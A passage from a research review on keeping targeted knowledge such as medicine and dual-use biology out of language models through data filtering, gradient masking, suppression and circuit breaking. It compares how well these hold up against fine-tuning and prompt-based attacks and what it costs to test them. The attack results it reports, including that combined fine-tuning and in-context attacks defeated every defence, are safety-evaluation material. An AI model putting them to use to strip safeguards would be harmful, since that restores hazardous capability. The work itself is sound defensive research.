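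This resembles the interaction in the invented example. The researchers suggest that the filter might matter even more in larger models, which could have enough capacity to learn medicine from the ordinary steps despite the suppression. The comparison used one model size and one random seed for fine-tuning, so it is better evidence that the two work well together than of how much each contributes.

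Glarou and Jaggi measure how much text a model needs to catch up with the unfiltered one, which also makes the interaction hard to express as a multiple. The unfiltered model needs no text, so its score is zero and other scores cannot be divided by it. They divide by the filtered model's score instead, which shows how much suppression adds to filtering but not how much filtering adds on its own. A slightly harder target, such as a loss 0.1 below the unfiltered model's, would avoid the problem because every model would then need some fine-tuning.

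O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering and circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, separately and together. To test whether models could use information supplied in the prompt, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. An expert should be able to answer the questions from memory, but a layperson should need the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking largely prevented this. It also made the filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples of the unwanted answers.

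Circuit breaking also needs the filter, because even harmless fine-tuning soon undid circuit breaking when it was used alone. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. Two defences that cover each other's weaknesses can look complete if researchers try only one kind of attack at a time, so a thorough test has to combine attacks as well as defences. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that repeats a search tool's results may give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the tool directly.

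Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with gradient masking in 64-million-parameter models trained on English and Spanish stories. They varied how much of the Spanish text the classifier caught and how much of the English text it flagged by mistake. Filtering removed the models' Spanish as well as masking did only when the classifier caught all the Spanish text. Masking was most clearly better when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of it. In most settings, masking also left the model worse at English, and this loss was greatest when the classifier was good. Which layer works better therefore depends on how accurate the labels are, so a comparison at a single level of accuracy could favour either.

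Rathi and Radford tested how different filters affect later refusal training. They fine-tuned chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse common health questions but answer ordinary requests, using three random seeds for each model. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

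They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers distinguished medical tokens from others nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out all of medicine may therefore find it easy to make the model refuse medical questions in general, but hard to make it refuse only those about infections.

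The order of the training text can also affect refusals. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that learned one task before another stored the two in separable circuits, which made later refusal training more targeted.

### What a fair comparison keeps equal

Filtering leaves less text to train on. If the filtered model trains for as many steps as the unfiltered one, it trains more on the remaining text, as in the Wikipedia experiment. If it trains for fewer steps, any weakness could come from the shorter training. Comparing models at equal compute is usually more useful because developers have to choose how to spend a fixed budget. Glarou and Jaggi did not correct for the extra compute that suppression uses, but the correction would probably be small.

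Architecture experiments also need to match network size. In their experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues gave each layer of the ordinary model an MLP with 2,048 units. Each layer of the modular model had 1,856 units in the core and 192 in each module. With one module on, both models had 2,048 active units per layer, so extra capacity could not explain the modular model's results.

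Filtering out a subject also changes the mix of text types in the training data, so O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with other scientific text. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core text and processed them exactly like the papers on sensitive subjects. A stricter control would be a placebo filter that removes the same amount of similar text on an unrelated subject, such as astronomy papers.

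Matching general ability is harder. A model that is worse at everything will also be worse at the target domain, and may take longer to learn it. In the Wikipedia experiment, gradient masking left the model slightly worse at general subjects than filtering did, so its resistance to fine-tuning could have been a side effect of being a weaker model. Shilov and colleagues tested this by taking the weakly filtered model after 8,500 training steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000, when each was about as good at general subjects as the finished masked model. They then fine-tuned all of them on biology in the same way.

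The masked model took about as many steps to recover as the unfinished weakly filtered model, and stayed ahead of the unfinished strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps, so general weakness alone does not explain its resistance. However, the masked model's loss on biology initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and the team suspects that some of its biology knowledge was only superficially erased. The control is imperfect because an unfinished model may respond to fine-tuning differently from one that completed training with a falling learning rate.

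The same problem affects smaller differences. In one comparison from the children's stories, Roland and colleagues' modular model reached 61% of the ordinary model's effective compute on a withheld topic, and the filtered model reached 65%. The modular model seems to have withheld slightly more, but part of that difference may be general weakness, because it also reached less on the general stories, 94% compared with 96% for the filtered model.

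At the smallest model size, Glarou and Jaggi set the strictness of token removal so that its general loss equalled that of suppression. For RMU, they tried many settings and kept the one that was hardest to undo, even if it did more general damage than suppression. This guards against the bias of comparing a carefully tuned method with rivals run on default settings. But methods with equal general loss can still do very different amounts of damage to related knowledge. For example, sharing optimizer records ruined performance on biology but left general loss unchanged.

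Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a difference is due to chance, but only for the stage that the team repeats. Shilov and colleagues averaged their Wikipedia results over three full training runs. Glarou and Jaggi repeated only the fine-tuning, which shows how much the attack varies but not how much the model would vary if it were pre-trained again. They also averaged the exam losses over four checkpoints from the last tenth of training. This smooths out brief fluctuations but doesn't show variation between runs, because all four checkpoints come from the same run.

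The test should also be independent of the filter. If a classifier does not recognise dentistry as medicine, the filter leaves dentistry in the training text. A test whose documents are picked by the same classifier then omits dentistry, which makes the filter look better than it is. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this risk for their test on web pages and add PubMed articles and medical exams, which their classifier did not select. In the Wikipedia experiment, the same topic classifier supplied both the training labels and the test articles. Rathi and Radford cleaned their medical test articles with the token-labelling procedure that also produced the training labels for their filter, though their exam questions do not depend on that procedure.

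Even a well-matched comparison may not show what caused a difference. For example, Rosati and colleagues dispute that the removal of information is the only reason the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* recovered more slowly.

### Why recovery budgets differ so much

The amount of text needed to undo a filter ranges from about 0.1 million tokens in one study to more than 300 million in another. The table shows how the three attacks differed.

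| | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target domain | Medicine | Biology | Dual-use biology |
| Parameters in the model | 1.03 billion | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Text used in the attack | Medical papers | Half biology, half other subjects | Biology papers |
| Target-domain tokens per step | 41,000 | 260,000 | About 33,000 |
| What the model had to match | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | Unfiltered model's loss on biology articles | Unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score |
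| Tokens needed to undo filtering | 0.10 million | 85 to 92 million | Not undone after 305 million |

Model size is not the main reason for the gap between the first two studies. Glarou and Jaggi also attacked a filtered model with 224 million parameters, close to the size of the Wikipedia model, and needed 120,000 tokens. The Wikipedia attack needed about 700 times as many.

A more likely reason is the size of the gap each attack had to close. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering had raised the loss on medical papers by only 0.21, so the model typically gave the right token about a fifth less probability. Their models had trained on educational web pages, so a few steps on PubMed may have closed much of this gap just by teaching the model how medical papers are written. Results from their 521-million-parameter model support this explanation. Before the attack, its loss on correct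 answers to medical exam questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time the attack had brought its loss on PubMed down to the unfiltered model's level, the difference on exam answers had grown slightly, to 1.54.

The Wikipedia models had already learned the style of an encyclopedia article from millions of words of Wikipedia on other subjects, so fine-tuning had to teach them mostly biology. The unfiltered model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The weakly filtered model caught up after fine-tuning on 85 million, a little over 60% as many.

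The attack settings widened the difference further. Each step of the Wikipedia attack used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice the entire budget that undid the filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. Glarou and Jaggi used only medical papers, whereas Shilov and colleagues mixed their biology text with an equal amount of text on other subjects, which their token count excludes. The added text probably helps preserve general ability but also pulls the model in other directions while it learns biology.

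O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attack could restore an exam score, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could restore a loss. The failure of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models to recover after 305 million tokens therefore does not mean that their filter was 3,000 times as strong as Glarou and Jaggi's.

Fixing the fine-tuning budget avoids some of these problems. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same sample of about 0.5 million tokens and recorded the best loss each one reached. The unfiltered model then has an ordinary score by which the other models' scores can be divided, and even a model that never fully recovers gets a score. But the size of the budget is still arbitrary. Half a million tokens is about five times the amount that undid filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, but only about two steps of the Wikipedia attack.

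### What it would take to cross all three layers

No published experiment appears to test data filtering, architecture changes and training objectives both separately and in combination. Studies of architecture usually compare a modular or masked model with a filtered one, rather than train a model that combines the two. Glarou and Jaggi list two missing comparisons as future work: suppression combined with token filtering, and suppression compared with Selective Gradient Masking.

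Runs that combine filtering with gradient masking also need careful definition, because the filter removes the labelled target text that gradient masking uses to train the reserved part of the network. If the filter removes all the labelled text, the reserved part has nothing to learn, and deleting it leaves a filtered model with a slightly smaller network. One solution would be to filter out only the documents that the classifier labels with the highest confidence and train the reserved part on the remaining labelled documents. The same rule could then apply in all eight runs.

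The suppression steps could also change the reserved part and remove the knowledge that masking is meant to collect there. The reserved part would then become worse at predicting the target domain, and the rest of the network would learn more from text that the classifier had missed. The suppression steps should therefore probably update only the parameters that the developer intends to keep.

The runs without masking need a control as well, because deleting any part of a network does some damage. A team could reserve a part of the same size for an unrelated subject and delete that instead. Jin and colleagues ran a similar check by deleting randomly chosen experts from one of their models.

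The computing cost would be modest at the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. At about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one training run on 20.6 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (1.03 \times 10^{9}) \times (20.6 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20}$$

Eight combinations with three seeds each make 24 runs, which would take about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. By the same rule, training one model from *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, so the whole experiment would need about 13% as much compute. That model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, which suggests roughly 2,000 for the experiment, or perhaps twice that if the smaller models use the hardware less efficiently. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the experiment would cost between $6,000 and $12,000.

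Tuning the strength of suppression would add more runs. Trying four strengths, as Glarou and Jaggi did, in every combination that includes suppression would raise the total from 24 runs to 60. Larger models would cost far more. Training each of the eight combinations only once at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* would take about 125,000 GPU-hours, or about $375,000 at the same price.

A team with less money could train only half of the combinations: one model with each intervention alone and one with all three. In the invented example, those four models score 50, 55, 60 and 25. The estimated effect of the module would be

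$$\frac{55+25}{2} - \frac{50+60}{2} = -15$$

when its true effect is −10. With only these four runs, the team cannot separate the module's effect from the interaction between the filter and suppression, so the module gets credit for 5 points that it did not contribute.
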